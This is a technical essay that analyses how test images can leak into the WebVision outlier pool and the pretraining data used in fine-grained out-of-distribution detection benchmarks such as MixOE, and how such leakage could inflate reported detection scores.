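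Matching category names as text would be much worse than using WordNet IDs. A search for "car" also finds railway passenger cars, freight cars and "cardigan". A search for "plane" finds the carpenter's tool, and a search for "bird" misses the brambling. WordNet IDs avoid all of these errors. WebVision's "kite" category has the ID of the bird of prey, so the filter correctly removes it.

A category's WordNet ID specifies only what the category is supposed to contain. If the search for "kite" also returned toys, the filter deletes those too, which does no harm. A category that stays in the pool is a more serious problem if it shares its name with a test concept, as the carpenter's plane does with the airplane, because its search may have returned images of that concept. WebVision's published query list can help find such cases.

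### Parts and associated objects

WordNet's is-a links record what a thing is, but not what it belongs to or what usually appears next to it in a photograph. Five WebVision categories illustrate this limit.

| Category | Parent in WordNet | Connection with a test concept | Removed by is-a links? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car wheel | Wheel | Part of a car | No |
| Car mirror | Mirror | Part of a car | No |
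| Wing | Airfoil | Part of an aeroplane | No |
| Aircraft carrier | Warship | Carries aircraft | No |
| Birdhouse | Shelter | Birds nest in it | No |

A strict filter for cars, aircraft and birds keeps all five, although a photograph of a car wheel often shows much of the car and an aircraft carrier usually has aircraft on deck. The ID for "wing" refers to the wing of an aeroplane, but a web search for the word could also return the wings of birds and butterflies, so this category might contain pictures related to three of the four test concepts.

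WordNet has a separate set of links for parts, which join "car mirror" to "car" and an airplane's wing to "airplane". Following these links as well would catch some of the missing categories, but not the aircraft carrier or the birdhouse, since neither is a part of anything on the list.

WordNet's definitions are more useful here. A birdhouse is defined as a shelter for birds and an aircraft carrier as a warship that carries planes, and the definitions of the other three categories mention a car or an airplane. Searching the definitions for such words would therefore find all five categories, but it would also produce false alarms, so a person still has to check the results. The search would miss objects such as traffic lights, whose definition mentions traffic but not cars, although photographs of them often show cars.

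At WebVision's average category size, dropping all five categories would remove about 12,000 images, or half a per cent of the collection. The loss is small, and there is little reason to keep these images when testing on cars, aircraft or birds. It is harder to decide where to stop removing categories. Many street scenes contain cars, and no list of categories will exclude them all, so beyond the obvious cases researchers have to look at the images themselves.

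### One bird filter for two problems

For a bird classifier, the outlier pool may contain some of the 200 ID species, which would weaken OE, and some of the 55 held-out species, which would leak test classes into training. Removing everything under "bird" in WordNet excludes both groups without the need to identify individual species.

Methods that deal with only one of these problems can make the other worse. *C-WOE*, a method for uncleaned pools, keeps every image but gives lower weights to those that appear to be ID and higher weights to those that appear to be real outliers, and it updates the weights during training. This should reduce the damage from ID species. But it can't replace a category filter, because held-out species are real outliers, and if the method works as intended, it gives leaked test species more influence.

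The filter's drawback is that it also removes birds that would be legitimate outliers. WebVision has ostriches, macaws and king penguins, none of which are ID or held-out species in the North American dataset. They would give the classifier examples of unfamiliar birds, which it lacks when its outliers are all furniture, dogs and buildings.

The ImageNet-200 pool of OpenOOD v1.5 keeps such relatives, yet plain OE still improved near-OOD detection only slightly. But that test covers many kinds of object, so it may understate the benefit for a classifier trained only on birds.

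Researchers could keep the harmless species and remove only the ID and held-out ones, but they would then depend much more on WebVision's labels. A brambling mislabelled as "goldfinch" is removed if both categories are dropped, but stays in the pool if only the brambling category is. A longer list of species to remove would not solve this. Albert (2022), in *Addressing Out of Distribution Label Noise in Webly Labelled Data*, hypothesised that most mislabelled WebVision pictures show something outside the thousand concepts. These could include birds of species WebVision never searched for.

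How much to remove also depends on what the test is meant to measure. A detector trained with macaws and penguins as outliers has learned to reject some unfamiliar birds before it is tested on the held-out ones. That is fair if its users could collect such pictures too. Removing all birds makes the test stricter and closer to the situation of a user who has no examples similar to the ID classes.

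MixOE partly makes up for the missing signal by blending ID images with unrelated outliers. Fleischmann and colleagues also blended pairs of ID images, reasoning that unknown aircraft are likely to look like something between two known ones. This improved detection of held-out variants, the finest level in their aircraft test, but lowered the overall score compared with MixOE.

### What happens without a filter

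The same study shows that results are hard to interpret when the pool is unfiltered. Fleischmann and colleagues trained on 1.26 million images from ImageNet 2010 and do not describe removing any categories, although one of them, Nathan Inkawhich, had also worked on MixOE. Their ID data were aircraft, and their coarse-grained outliers came from Stanford Dogs, Places365 and Stanford Cars. ImageNet has many pictures of dogs and cars, and the Stanford Dogs pictures came from ImageNet.

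In the aircraft test, the methods trained on outliers perfectly separated these coarse-grained images from unknown aircraft. Some of that success may come from the dogs and cars in the training data. Measuring how much would require a second run on a filtered pool.

Plain OE also lowered the accuracy of Fleischmann and colleagues' aircraft classifier from 92.1% to 91.1%. In the MixOE study, which used the filtered WebVision pool, accuracy on aircraft fell by only half a percentage point. Aircraft in the unfiltered pool would explain the difference, but so might the training schedule, since Fleischmann and colleagues trained for 100 passes over the data and the MixOE study fine-tuned for ten.

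### Who has reused the filtered WebVision set

The June 2026 study *Dual Feature Decoupling for Fine-Grained OOD Detection* reuses the filtered MixOE pool and all four test environments. Its only stated reason for the filtering is "to avoid introducing images of the same category as ID and OOD". It does not list the removed category IDs or report checking the remaining images.

Its baseline scores for aircraft match the averages of the three divisions in the MixOE study, so they are not independent evidence about the pool. If some images of birds or aircraft got past the filter, they could have raised the scores of both the older methods and the new one. The methods might still rank in the same order, but their scores would be too high.

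Shinohara and colleagues left cars in their pool, which is reasonable because they don't test on cars. They don't say how they selected the images or how many they removed, so it is unclear whether their pool resembles MixOE's.

Shinohara and colleagues also report surprisingly high scores. With birds as the ID data and held-out species as the outliers, they give plain MixOE an AUROC of 99.3%, while the June 2026 study lists 79.7% for the corresponding version. A leaky filter could raise a score, but the choice of test images more likely explains such a large gap. Every accuracy they give for birds is a multiple of 1/800. That fits the 809 validation images in the first division, which yield 800 when processed in full batches of 32, but not its 8,547 test images. If their outliers also came from the validation data, they were WebVision pictures like those used in training rather than unknown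 birds.

Other papers keep the held-out-class design but replace the web pool with artificial outliers. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses the MixOE splits of North American Birds and trains on generated images. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) makes its outliers from the ID images and chose its own held-out test classes, ten for aircraft and 46 for cars. Outliers made only from ID images need no category filter, but if an image generator was trained on web photographs, those photographs probably included the held-out species.

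## How test information can survive the filter

Zhang and colleagues state that the remaining outliers reveal no information about the test, and they base this mainly on the filter. They also print a few sample outliers, none of which is a car, a butterfly or an aircraft. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small. If 1% of the pool showed one of the four test concepts, ten random pictures would contain none of them about nine times out of ten.

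Their explanation of OE's success with coarse-grained outliers also depends on this statement being true, because if cars remained in the pool, some of that success would come from training on cars.

Test-related pictures can stay in the pool if the filter keeps their labels. The filter also doesn't change what the network learned before training on the pool.

### Pictures under the wrong label

The filter keeps a photograph of a heron if a search for "terrapin" returned it. To see how common such errors are, Albert surveyed mini-WebVision, which consists of the collection's first 50 categories. *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions* (2019) reports 137,000 images in those categories. Albert sorted three random subsets of 2,000 images as follows.

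| What the picture shows | Share | Images out of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The class on its label | 70.30% | 4,218 |
| Another class on the list | 5.32% | 319 |
| Something outside the list | 24.38% | 1,463 |

With 6,000 images, chance alone could shift the 5.32% by about 0.6 percentage points either way. A bigger worry is that these 50 categories may not resemble the ones the filter keeps. All 50 are animals, and 18 are birds, which the filter removes. *Supplementary material for Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data* (Albert, Ortego and colleagues, 2022) shows example pictures for 20 categories: ten birds, five salamanders and newts, and five turtles. The retained pool is mostly categories such as tools, buildings, furniture and dogs, and according to WebVision's own annotation, label accuracy varies enormously between categories.

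The survey still allows a rough estimate of how many test-related pictures remain. Let w be the share of retained images that show a different listed class from the one on their label, and r the share of those that belong to a removed category. The number left in the pool is then

$$N = 1{,}948{,}000 \times w \times r$$

With w = 5.32% and r = 20%, N is about 21,000, or slightly more than 1% of the pool. A random draw of 70,000 images would include about 750 of them. MixOE trains on batches with 32 outliers, so about three in ten batches would contain at least one test-related image. Plain OE uses 64 outliers per batch, so about half of its batches would.

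The estimate assumes that the error rate for 50 animal categories holds for the whole retained pool. It also sets r to 20%, the share of WebVision's images that the filter removed, which assumes that wrong pictures fall into each category in proportion to its size. Search errors are unlikely to be spread that evenly. A wrong picture under "mud turtle" probably shows another turtle, which is unrelated to the test, while one under "brambling" probably shows another finch and is removed with the rest of its category. If errors mostly stay within such families, the true number is well below 21,000. If r is instead 8%, the share of the thousand categories that fall strictly under the four concepts (79 of them), the estimate drops to about 8,300 images in the pool and 300 in the draw.

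Other factors raise the number. The survey apparently compared each picture only with the 50 classes of mini-WebVision, so a sports car under "terrapin" would count as outside the list, although WebVision has a category for sports cars. If the list had included all thousand categories, some of the 24.38% would have moved into the 5.32%. The 24.38% can also include birds without a WebVision category, such as pigeons.

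| Wrong pictures counted (w) | Share showing a test concept (r) | Left in the pool | In 70,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.32% | 8% | 8,300 | 300 |
| 5.32% | 20% | 20,700 | 750 |
| 29.70% | 8% | 46,300 | 1,700 |
| 29.70% | 20% | 115,700 | 4,200 |

The last row is almost certainly too high, because many stray search results show no test concept. Krause, Sapp and colleagues (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition*, checked 1,000 Google results for each of several groups of searches. In the searches for butterfly and moth species, 34.2% of the results showed neither. Typical strays were a map of a bird's range and a T-shirt with the silhouette of a dog. A few hundred test-related pictures in the draw seems a fair guess, and a few thousand is possible. The number would be zero only if no search for a retained category had returned a stray bird,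 car, butterfly or aircraft.

These leftovers would have different effects. If they were split among the four concepts in the same proportions as the 79 categories, about 560 of the 750 would be birds. For a bird classifier, the other 190 would leak coarse-grained test concepts. The birds would include some known and some held-out species, but many would belong to neither group.

The same picture can also appear in the collection under two labels. Krause and colleagues found web images that appeared in the results for more than one category, sometimes because the categories had similar names or shared a location, and dropped all of them from their filtered training sets. If WebVision contains a photograph under both "crane" and "lakeside", the MixOE filter deletes one copy and leaves the other.

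Human checking doesn't prevent this. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) found 789 ImageNet validation images with an identical copy in the ImageNet training set, and for 778 of these the two copies had different labels.

### Test objects in the background

A photograph of a lake with a heron at the edge is a correct result for "lakeside". It would be among the 70.30% of images with a correct label in the survey, so the estimate above excludes it. Many WebVision categories have correct images that also show something else. Photographs of parking meters usually show parked cars, and a tow truck often has a car behind it. Butterflies settle on daisies, and small birds ride on the backs of buffalo.

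Such pictures could easily outnumber the mislabelled ones. If 70.30% of the retained images have correct labels, about 1.37 million do. If only 1% of them also showed a bird, car, butterfly or aircraft, the pool would contain nearly 14,000 more test-related pictures, two thirds as many as wrong labels are estimated to contribute.

A figure from a different benchmark suggests that 1% is not excessive. For the CIFAR tests in OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues use scene photographs from Places365 as test outliers, with 1,305 images removed because their content overlapped with CIFAR classes. If the photographs came from the 36,500-image Places365 validation set, 3.6% were removed. The comparison is loose because CIFAR has ships, dogs and trucks as well as birds, cars and aeroplanes, and a scene photograph shows more than a close-up of a teapot. But none of these pictures had an object label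 that could have revealed the overlap.

How much a network learns from a background object is less clear. OE trains it to give every class equal probability for the picture as a whole, and it can learn to do this from the lake without using the heron. The heron may also be tiny. Many ImageNet networks take 224-by-224-pixel pictures, and a bird that fills 2% of one covers about as many pixels as an entire image from 80 Million Tiny Images. One background heron therefore probably reveals much less than one close-up under the wrong label. In the pasting version of MixOE, the amount revealed also depends on chance, because the patch cut from a pool image may contain the whole bird or none of it.

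Backgrounds also help in a legitimate way, since a real user would get the same benefit. The pool has many pictures of streets, car parks and buildings, which also appear in the test photographs of cars. A bird classifier that has learned to be unsure about streets will be unsure about a car on a street, even if it never saw a car in the pool. The problem arises only when the pool's street pictures also contain cars, as street pictures on the web usually do.

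### Copies of test pictures

The pool may also contain the test photographs themselves. Krause and colleagues faced this problem because they trained classifiers only on Google results and then tested them on established datasets. For birds, they searched for the scientific names of 10,982 species and compared the results with the test images of two datasets, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), which has 200 species, and Birdsnap, which has 500.

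Krause and colleagues compared pictures using a network trained to judge how alike two pictures are, and turned its output for each picture into a string of binary digits. The distance between two pictures is the number of digits that differ. Identical pictures have a distance of 0, copies with another resolution or a slightly different crop mostly stay below 8, and different views by the same photographer reach about 10. Beyond that, nearly all pairs are distinct pictures. A person checked 183 pairs at a distance of 16 and found none that were too similar. To be more cautious still, Krause and colleagues set the limit at 18 and removed 2,996 web images.

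Many of the 2,996 were therefore probably not copies. Several web images can also match the same test picture, so the count doesn't measure how much of the test set was on the web. Still, the count shows that a web search for birds can return enough lookalikes of test pictures to make a check worthwhile.

The filtered WebVision data is less likely to contain copies of test images than those search results, because most copies of a bird photograph would turn up in a search for birds, and the filter has deleted the bird categories. A copy survives only if a search for something else found it. How likely that is depends on where the test pictures came from, which differs among the four MixOE datasets.

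The butterfly dataset carries the most risk of leakage. *Fine-Grained Representation Learning and Recognition by Exploiting Hierarchical Semantic Embedding* (2018) reports that some of the dataset's 25,279 images are photographs of specimens, and that the pictures of live butterflies came from searches for species names on Google, Flickr, Bing, Baidu and other sites. Google and Flickr are also WebVision's two sources.

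The risk is lower for aircraft. According to *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft* (2013), the pictures came from Airliners.net, a site for aircraft spotters, and only from about ten photographers who had given permission. A Google search could still have returned pages from that site. For North American Birds, Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015), in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, worked with birdwatchers and experts to collect 48,562 images. Their involvement lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because birdwatchers also post on Flickr.

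*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) searched the ImageNet training set for duplicates of images from twelve datasets, including two of the four datasets here, and counted the copies. ImageNet covers the same thousand concepts as WebVision.

| Dataset | Test images | With a duplicate in ImageNet | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 8,041 | 14 | 0.17% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 3,333 | 1 | 0.03% |
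| Birdsnap | 2,443 | 23 | 0.94% |

The search threshold produced some false alarms but very few misses, so these numbers are close to a worst case. If the car duplicates are evenly spread, about three of the 1,831 held-out car images in the first MixOE division have a copy in ImageNet. WebVision has about twice as many images as ImageNet, but the filter has removed most of the categories where a copy would appear. Exact copies therefore look like a minor problem for cars and aircraft. The butterfly dataset, where copies are most likely, was not among the twelve datasets searched.

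Near-copies are harder to rule out. Photographers often upload several pictures from one outing, so two different files can show the same bird on the same branch. Ramos and colleagues found more near-identical pictures than identical ones in many of their comparisons. Their method was likely to miss many altered copies. In a trial with pictures they had rotated, cropped, recoloured or blurred themselves, it recognised only 16% at the threshold they chose for near-identical images.

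### Shared sources and styles

Even with every bird, car, butterfly and aircraft removed, the pool could still contain images from sources similar to those of the test images. In the MixOE environments, this can help only with coarse-grained outliers. The held-out bird species come from the same dataset as the known ones, so both groups have similar resolution, framing and photographers. Cars and butterflies come from other datasets, and a bird classifier could detect some of them because they look like typical search results, regardless of what they show.

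Averages over the three divisions in the MixOE study show how differently OE affects the two kinds of outlier.

| ID data | Coarse-grained, MSP | Coarse-grained, OE | Fine-grained, MSP | Fine-grained, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 71.2 | 98.8 | 21.4 | 20.1 |
| Cars | 87.4 | 99.9 | 56.1 | 52.5 |
| Butterflies | 88.5 | 93.4 | 32.8 | 31.0 |
| Birds | 68.7 | 98.0 | 22.4 | 21.4 |

*TNR95 in per cent, averaged from the results that Zhang and colleagues report for each division.*

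OE raises every coarse-grained score and lowers every fine-grained one. A network that had learned to recognise the pool's style would produce this pattern, but so would one that had learned to reject unfamiliar objects. With butterflies as the ID data, OE still misses 6.6% of coarse-grained outliers, compared with 2% or less in the other environments. Many of the butterfly pictures came from Google and Flickr, like the pool, so in that environment a network can't use the look of a search result to tell outliers from ID images.

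The shared source cannot be the whole explanation, because EnergyOE, a method related to OE that uses a different scoring function, detects 97.6% of coarse-grained outliers in the butterfly environment after training on the same pool. The butterfly dataset also mixes specimens with live insects, which may make its known classes harder to distinguish from everything else. Separating style from content would require repeating the test with a pool and coarse-grained outliers that come from unrelated sources.

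If any held-out bird species remained in the pool, their presence gave plain OE no visible advantage in detecting them in the fine-grained columns. This is less reassuring than it seems, because known species would have remained too, and training on those lowers the score.

### Settings chosen on leaked images

The tuning outliers in the MixOE study are a random subset of the filtered pool, so if 1% of the pool's images show test concepts, about 1% of the tuning outliers do too.

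Tuning can pass on very little information. For each version of MixOE, Zhang and colleagues tried three values for each of two settings, or nine combinations. Picking one of nine conveys at most 3.2 bits of information, which is far too little to describe a bird. The version that averages pixels ended up with the same two values in all four environments, which suggests that the choice hardly depended on the details of the tuning images.

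Their tuning could also have leaked a little test information, because they chose the settings on one division of each dataset and used them for all three. Eight of the ten aircraft variants held out in the second division are known classes in the first. If they tuned on the first division, they used pictures of those eight variants to choose settings for a test in which the same variants are outliers. But the pictures served as examples of known aircraft, so the effect is probably negligible.

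Tuning directly on the test outliers, as the ODIN paper did, is much more serious. ODIN changes each image slightly before scoring it, and the best size for that change may depend on the exact outliers in the test. The MixOE study therefore left this step out of its ODIN baseline and tuned only the temperature, a number that flattens or sharpens the softmax probabilities. A detector can also benefit if test outliers are used to decide when to stop training. OpenOOD v1.5 uses its validation images for that decision as well.

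### What the network learned before it saw the pool

All classifiers in the MixOE study start from weights trained on ImageNet, as is common in fine-grained recognition. ImageNet includes the 79 categories of birds, cars, butterflies and aircraft that the filter is meant to remove from WebVision. At an average of about 1,280 images per category, the network has already trained on roughly 100,000 labelled pictures of the four test concepts. By comparison, wrong labels leave an estimated 750 pictures of those concepts in a 70,000-image draw from the pool.

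A bird image left in the outlier pool trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on birds, whereas ImageNet pretraining trains it to classify birds and so gives it features that distinguish species. Those features may help it detect that an unknown species differs from all the known ones. House finches and bald eagles, for example, are both North American birds and ImageNet categories, so a network with ImageNet weights was trained on labeled images of them even if they are not among the bird classifier's classes.

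*Bilinear CNNs for Fine-grained Visual Recognition* (2015) points out that aeroplanes are less common in ImageNet than birds, so exposure differs between the test environments. This difference does not seem to determine the scores. The plain MSP detector identifies 22.4% of unknown birds and 21.4% of unknown aircraft, although ImageNet has 59 bird categories and only four aircraft categories. It identifies 56.1% of unknown cars, for which ImageNet has ten categories.

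The overlap can include individual pictures. The dataset page for *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) warns that its images overlap with ImageNet and advises caution with any network pretrained on Flickr images. A blog post, *Overlap Between ImageNet and CUB*, lists only 23 pairs of identical files. It also reports that the developers of another network had found 22 among the 5,794 CUB test images. Both counts may miss resized or recompressed copies.

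Zhang and colleagues themselves criticize an earlier study for overlap between ImageNet and its test data. In *Deep Transfer Learning for Multiple Class Novelty Detection*, Perera and Patel (2019) trained on labelled ImageNet pictures as outliers and tested on unknown bird species from CUB and unknown dog breeds from Stanford Dogs. ImageNet contains birds, and Stanford Dogs is a subset of ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues call the requirement for labelled outliers unrealistic and say that the overlap makes detection arguably trivial.

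Perera and Patel trained one network both to classify the known classes and to classify the ImageNet categories. The second task was meant to create features that respond to all sorts of objects and count as evidence against every known class. They also added a loss that penalises high scores for wrong classes. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, AUROC rose from 93.1% to 95.8% on birds (100 known and 100 unknown species) and from 76.6% to 82.5% on dogs (60 known and 60 unknown breeds).

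"Trivial" looks too strong for the dog breeds. Before the experiment, the network had learned to recognise the unknown breeds from labelled pictures in ImageNet, yet ordinary fine-tuning reached only 76.6%. After fine-tuning on 60 breeds, the network evidently no longer gave reliably low scores to the other 60.

Perera and Patel also varied the outliers in the bird test, which gives some idea of how much the birds among them mattered.

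| Outliers used in training | AUROC on unknown birds |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 93.1% |
| Stanford Dogs | 94.5% |
| Caltech-256 | 95.3% |
| ImageNet | 95.8% |

About half of the improvement remained when every outlier was a dog. The rest may come from the birds in ImageNet or from its greater variety, the explanation Perera and Patel prefer. The results with Caltech-256, a collection of 256 kinds of object, can't settle which is right because it also includes some birds. The networks in all four rows start from ImageNet weights, so none of the results show how a network never trained on birds would perform.

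Krause and colleagues used such a network for part of their work on Stanford Dogs, with weights trained on a version of ImageNet without the dogs. The equivalent for MixOE would be to delete the 79 categories from ImageNet and retrain the starting network. That would take far more computation than ten passes over a small bird dataset, and the bird classifier would probably be less accurate.

### Do comparisons between methods survive?

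Researchers usually reply that everyone starts from the same weights. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* argues that duplicates don't make its results less comparable with earlier ones, because researchers normally fine-tune ImageNet networks without removing them. For CIFAR, where it compared its networks with others trained from scratch, it excluded the duplicates from testing. Its best CIFAR-10 network recognised 99.27% of the 137 duplicates, but removing them changed its accuracy on the whole test set only from 98.04% to 98.02%.

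The reply fits the MixOE study well with respect to the weights. MSP, ODIN, OE and MixOE all build on the same kind of ImageNet-trained classifier, so any bird features it had learned were available to all four methods. If MixOE detects 4.3 percentage points more unknown birds than MSP, the shared starting point is unlikely to be the reason. However, the absolute scores may be much lower for a user whose unknown inputs are absent from ImageNet, such as rare machine parts.

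Some methods may still use more of the information in the weights than others. Perera and Patel tested KNFST, a detector that compares a picture's features with those of the known classes. They used both the original ImageNet features and features fine-tuned on the known classes. With a VGG16 network, fine-tuning improved KNFST on three of the four datasets. The exception was Stanford Dogs, the dataset whose unknown classes the network had learned from ImageNet. There, the original features scored 64.9% and the fine-tuned ones 63.3%. The difference is small, but one would expect it if fine-tuning erased some of the network's knowledge of the unknown breeds.

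The reply does not hold for leakage through the pool. If the pool leaks, training with plain OE uses twice as many leaked pictures as training with MixOE, while MSP and ODIN use none in training. A leak would therefore affect a comparison between OE and MSP. It would also favour OE over the newer MixOE, so leakage is a poor explanation for MixOE's lead on fine-grained outliers.

The shared-weights argument is also becoming weaker as researchers move from ImageNet networks to models like CLIP, which learn from hundreds of millions of captioned web pictures. These models train on different collections, many of them unpublished. Collections this large almost certainly include birds, cars, butterflies and aircraft, along with most other things a researcher might choose as test outliers. OpenOOD v1.5 normally requires classifiers to train only on ID images, but it makes an exception for CLIP and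 DINOv2, another large pretrained model.

Ramos and colleagues searched LAION, a set of about 400 million captioned web pictures, for identical and near-identical copies of images from standard benchmarks. They found copies of 4.64% of the ImageNet images and 10.67% of the Open Images images. The second figure matters for OOD detection because OpenImage-O, one of OpenOOD's ImageNet test sets, consists of pictures from Open Images. If the same rate applies to OpenImage-O, the training data of a model trained on LAION includes about one in ten of its outliers.

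They then tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION, on the ImageNet validation set. It correctly classified 67.7% of the 2,281 images that had a copy in LAION, compared with 54.8% of a random sample of the same size. Memorization is the obvious explanation, but widely reposted pictures may also be clearer and more typical than average, which the random sample does not control for. Accuracy on the full set was 54.2%, and removing the copied images lowered it only to 53.5%.

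These copies of individual pictures are the narrowest form of overlap. Even if none of them show a particular "unknown" bird species, LAION can still contain thousands of other photographs of it, captioned with its name. Two detectors built on models with different pretraining may therefore differ in how many images of the "unknown" species their pretraining data included, so a higher score alone isn't enough to conclude that a detector's method is better.

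## What overlap does to measured detection scores

Test images that leak into the outlier pool can help only the methods that train on it. Simple algebra gives a rough estimate of how much a small leak can matter, because an ideal classifier trained with outlier exposure has one best prediction for each image, and test outliers in the pool change that prediction predictably.

### The best prediction for a single picture

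The OE objective adds the usual loss on ID images to λ times a loss that favours flat predictions on pool images. For a picture x, let p_in(x) be its density among the ID images, meaning how common such pictures are there, and let p_aux(x) be its density in the pool. Let P(k | x) be the true probability that an ID image looking like x belongs to class k. The part of the objective that depends on the prediction for x is then

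$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[p_{\text{in}}(x)\,P(k\mid x)+\frac{\lambda\,p_{\text{aux}}(x)}{K}\right]\log f_k(x)$$

The data fix the K numbers in square brackets. Training can change only the probabilities f_k, which must sum to one. With a Lagrange multiplier for that constraint, the minimum comes where every bracket divided by its f_k gives the same number, so each f_k is proportional to its bracket. The brackets add up to p_in + λp_aux, and dividing by this total gives

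$$f_k^*(x)=w\,P(k\mid x)+(1-w)\,\frac{1}{K},\qquad w=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{aux}}(x)}$$

The ideal prediction mixes the ordinary class probabilities, with weight w, and the uniform distribution. It is flatter for pictures that are more common in the pool.

Suppose a share e of the pool comes from the test outliers, which have density t(x), and the rest from unrelated images with density q(x). Then p_aux = (1 − e)q + et. An unknown bird that closely resembles a known species is typical of the test outliers, less typical of the ID images and almost absent from the clean pool. To illustrate this with invented values, let t = 50, p_in = 1, q = 0.01 and λ = 1. Only the ratios between the densities matter. With a clean pool, w = 1/1.01 = 0.99. If 1% of the pool comes from the test outliers, p_aux is 0.0099 + 0.5 = 0.51, and w falls to 0.66.

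| Leaked share of the pool | w | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.16 |

*The last column assumes 200 species and a true probability of 0.95 for the most likely one.*

If the threshold that keeps 95% of known birds is 0.8, a detector trained on the clean pool misses this bird, while one trained on the pool with a 1% leak catches it, even though the two pools share 99% of their images. With λ = 0.5, the value used in the 2018 image experiments, w would still fall to 0.80.

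For a coarse-grained outlier such as a car, p_in is tiny because hardly any known bird looks like one. If p_in is 0.0001 and q is still 0.01, w is already about 0.01 without any leak, so leaked cars barely change it. The exception is a region where the clean pool has no pictures either. Without a leak, the objective sets no target there, and the prediction depends on how the network generalises from other pictures. Even the slightest leak would make an ideal classifier's prediction flat in that region.

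### Why a real network may react less

The ideal classifier has unlimited data and can set each prediction separately. In the MixOE experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained the network on the ID images for 90 passes before briefly fine-tuning it with outliers. A 1% leak would add only about 700 test pictures to the fine-tuning, and most would be used once, while each picture of a known bird is used ten times. Unknown birds share many features with known ones, so training on the known birds also keeps the network's confidence on unknown birds high.

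Shared features can also have the opposite effect, because a network that becomes less confident about one leaked hummingbird will probably become less confident about other hummingbirds too, including test pictures that never leaked. So although the algebra gives reason to worry about a 1% leak, an actual score could move by much less than in the example.

### Results with the filtered WebVision pool

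MixOE blends ID images with pool images to try to cover the unknown birds without any leakage. At each training step, it draws the ID image's share of the blend from a symmetric Beta distribution. The network therefore trains on blends ranging from nearly pure ID to nearly pure outlier, and learns to become gradually less confident as the outlier's share grows. If the ID share were always zero, the method would reduce to plain OE.

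Zhang and colleagues report how much each method changed TNR95 compared with plain MSP, averaged over three divisions of the classes.

| Method | Aircraft | Cars | Butterflies | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN (no outlier pool) | +11.2 / −1.0 | +11.4 / −5.6 | +7.0 / +0.4 | +8.8 / −0.4 |
| Plain OE | +27.6 / −1.3 | +12.5 / −3.6 | +4.9 / −1.8 | +29.3 / −1.0 |
| MixOE, averaging | +20.0 / +6.1 | +12.2 / +6.9 | +6.4 / +5.7 | +17.6 / +4.3 |
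| MixOE, pasting | +28.0 / +8.0 | +12.5 / +12.8 | +5.4 / +7.4 | +23.2 / +4.3 |

*Change in percentage points, coarse-grained / fine-grained.*

Leaked cars, butterflies or aircraft would raise the bird classifier's coarse-grained figures. ODIN never sees the pool, so comparing its row with OE's gives some idea of how much of OE's gain could come from a leak. On cars, ODIN achieves nearly all of OE's coarse-grained gain, and on butterflies it does better than OE, so a leak is not needed to explain gains of that size. On aircraft and birds, though, OE gains 16 and 20 points more than ODIN, and some of that difference could come from leaked images.

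The fine-grained gains of MixOE are harder to attribute to leakage. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on blends of two ID images, without any pool images. This improved fine-grained detection, though less than MixOE did, and rarely improved coarse-grained detection. At least part of the benefit on unknown species therefore comes from blending itself. MixOE with pasting also raised classification accuracy by 1.1 points on average, while plain OE lowered it by 0.3 points. The researchers suspect that blends close to the ID images serve as extra training data, which would matter in datasets with only tens of pictures per class.

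The experiments don't include a run on the unfiltered pool. If OE had scored the same with the 491,000 removed images put back, the much smaller number that slipped past the filter could hardly have mattered. A higher score would have shown that such images help, and roughly how much. The aircraft classifier would have been a poor test, since OE already detects 98.8% of its coarse-grained outliers and has little room to improve. For fine-grained outliers the result would have been ambiguous, because an unfiltered pool also brings back known species, which lower the score. The table shows that OE works on coarse-grained outliers with a pool that contains few of them, but not how well it would work with none.

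### One classifier, two pools

Another way to study overlap is to change the outlier pool while keeping the classifier and tests the same. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) did this in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with OE on the 300K random images and, in a separate run, on YFCC-15M, a collection of Flickr photographs. They concluded that OE does well on the usual benchmarks largely because the 300K images resemble the test outliers.

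| Test outliers | No pool | 300K random images | YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 94.5 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Textures | 91.5 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 96.9 | 99.0 | 98.2 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 96.1 | 98.5 | 94.5 |
| iSUN scenes | 95.5 | 98.6 | 94.6 |
| Places365 scenes | 91.6 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| Average | 94.4 | 98.6 | 97.6 |

*AUROC in per cent, with the largest raw output as the score, from the results of Wang and colleagues.*

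The 300K images lead by one point on average, but only because of resized LSUN and iSUN. Without those two rows, YFCC-15M would be ahead, at 99.1% against 98.6%. Resized LSUN is also a doubtful test. Zhang and colleagues left it out of OpenOOD v1.5 because obvious artefacts in its images make detection trivial.

The Places365 row is the most interesting for leakage. The 300K images exclude the Places classes, whereas people often upload photographs of beaches, streets and forests to Flickr. The pool with Flickr photographs is therefore likely to contain more of the test scenes, and it gives the higher score, as we would expect from leakage. Full-size Flickr photographs may also look more like Places365 images once both are shrunk to CIFAR's resolution, so shared content is only one possible reason for the higher score.

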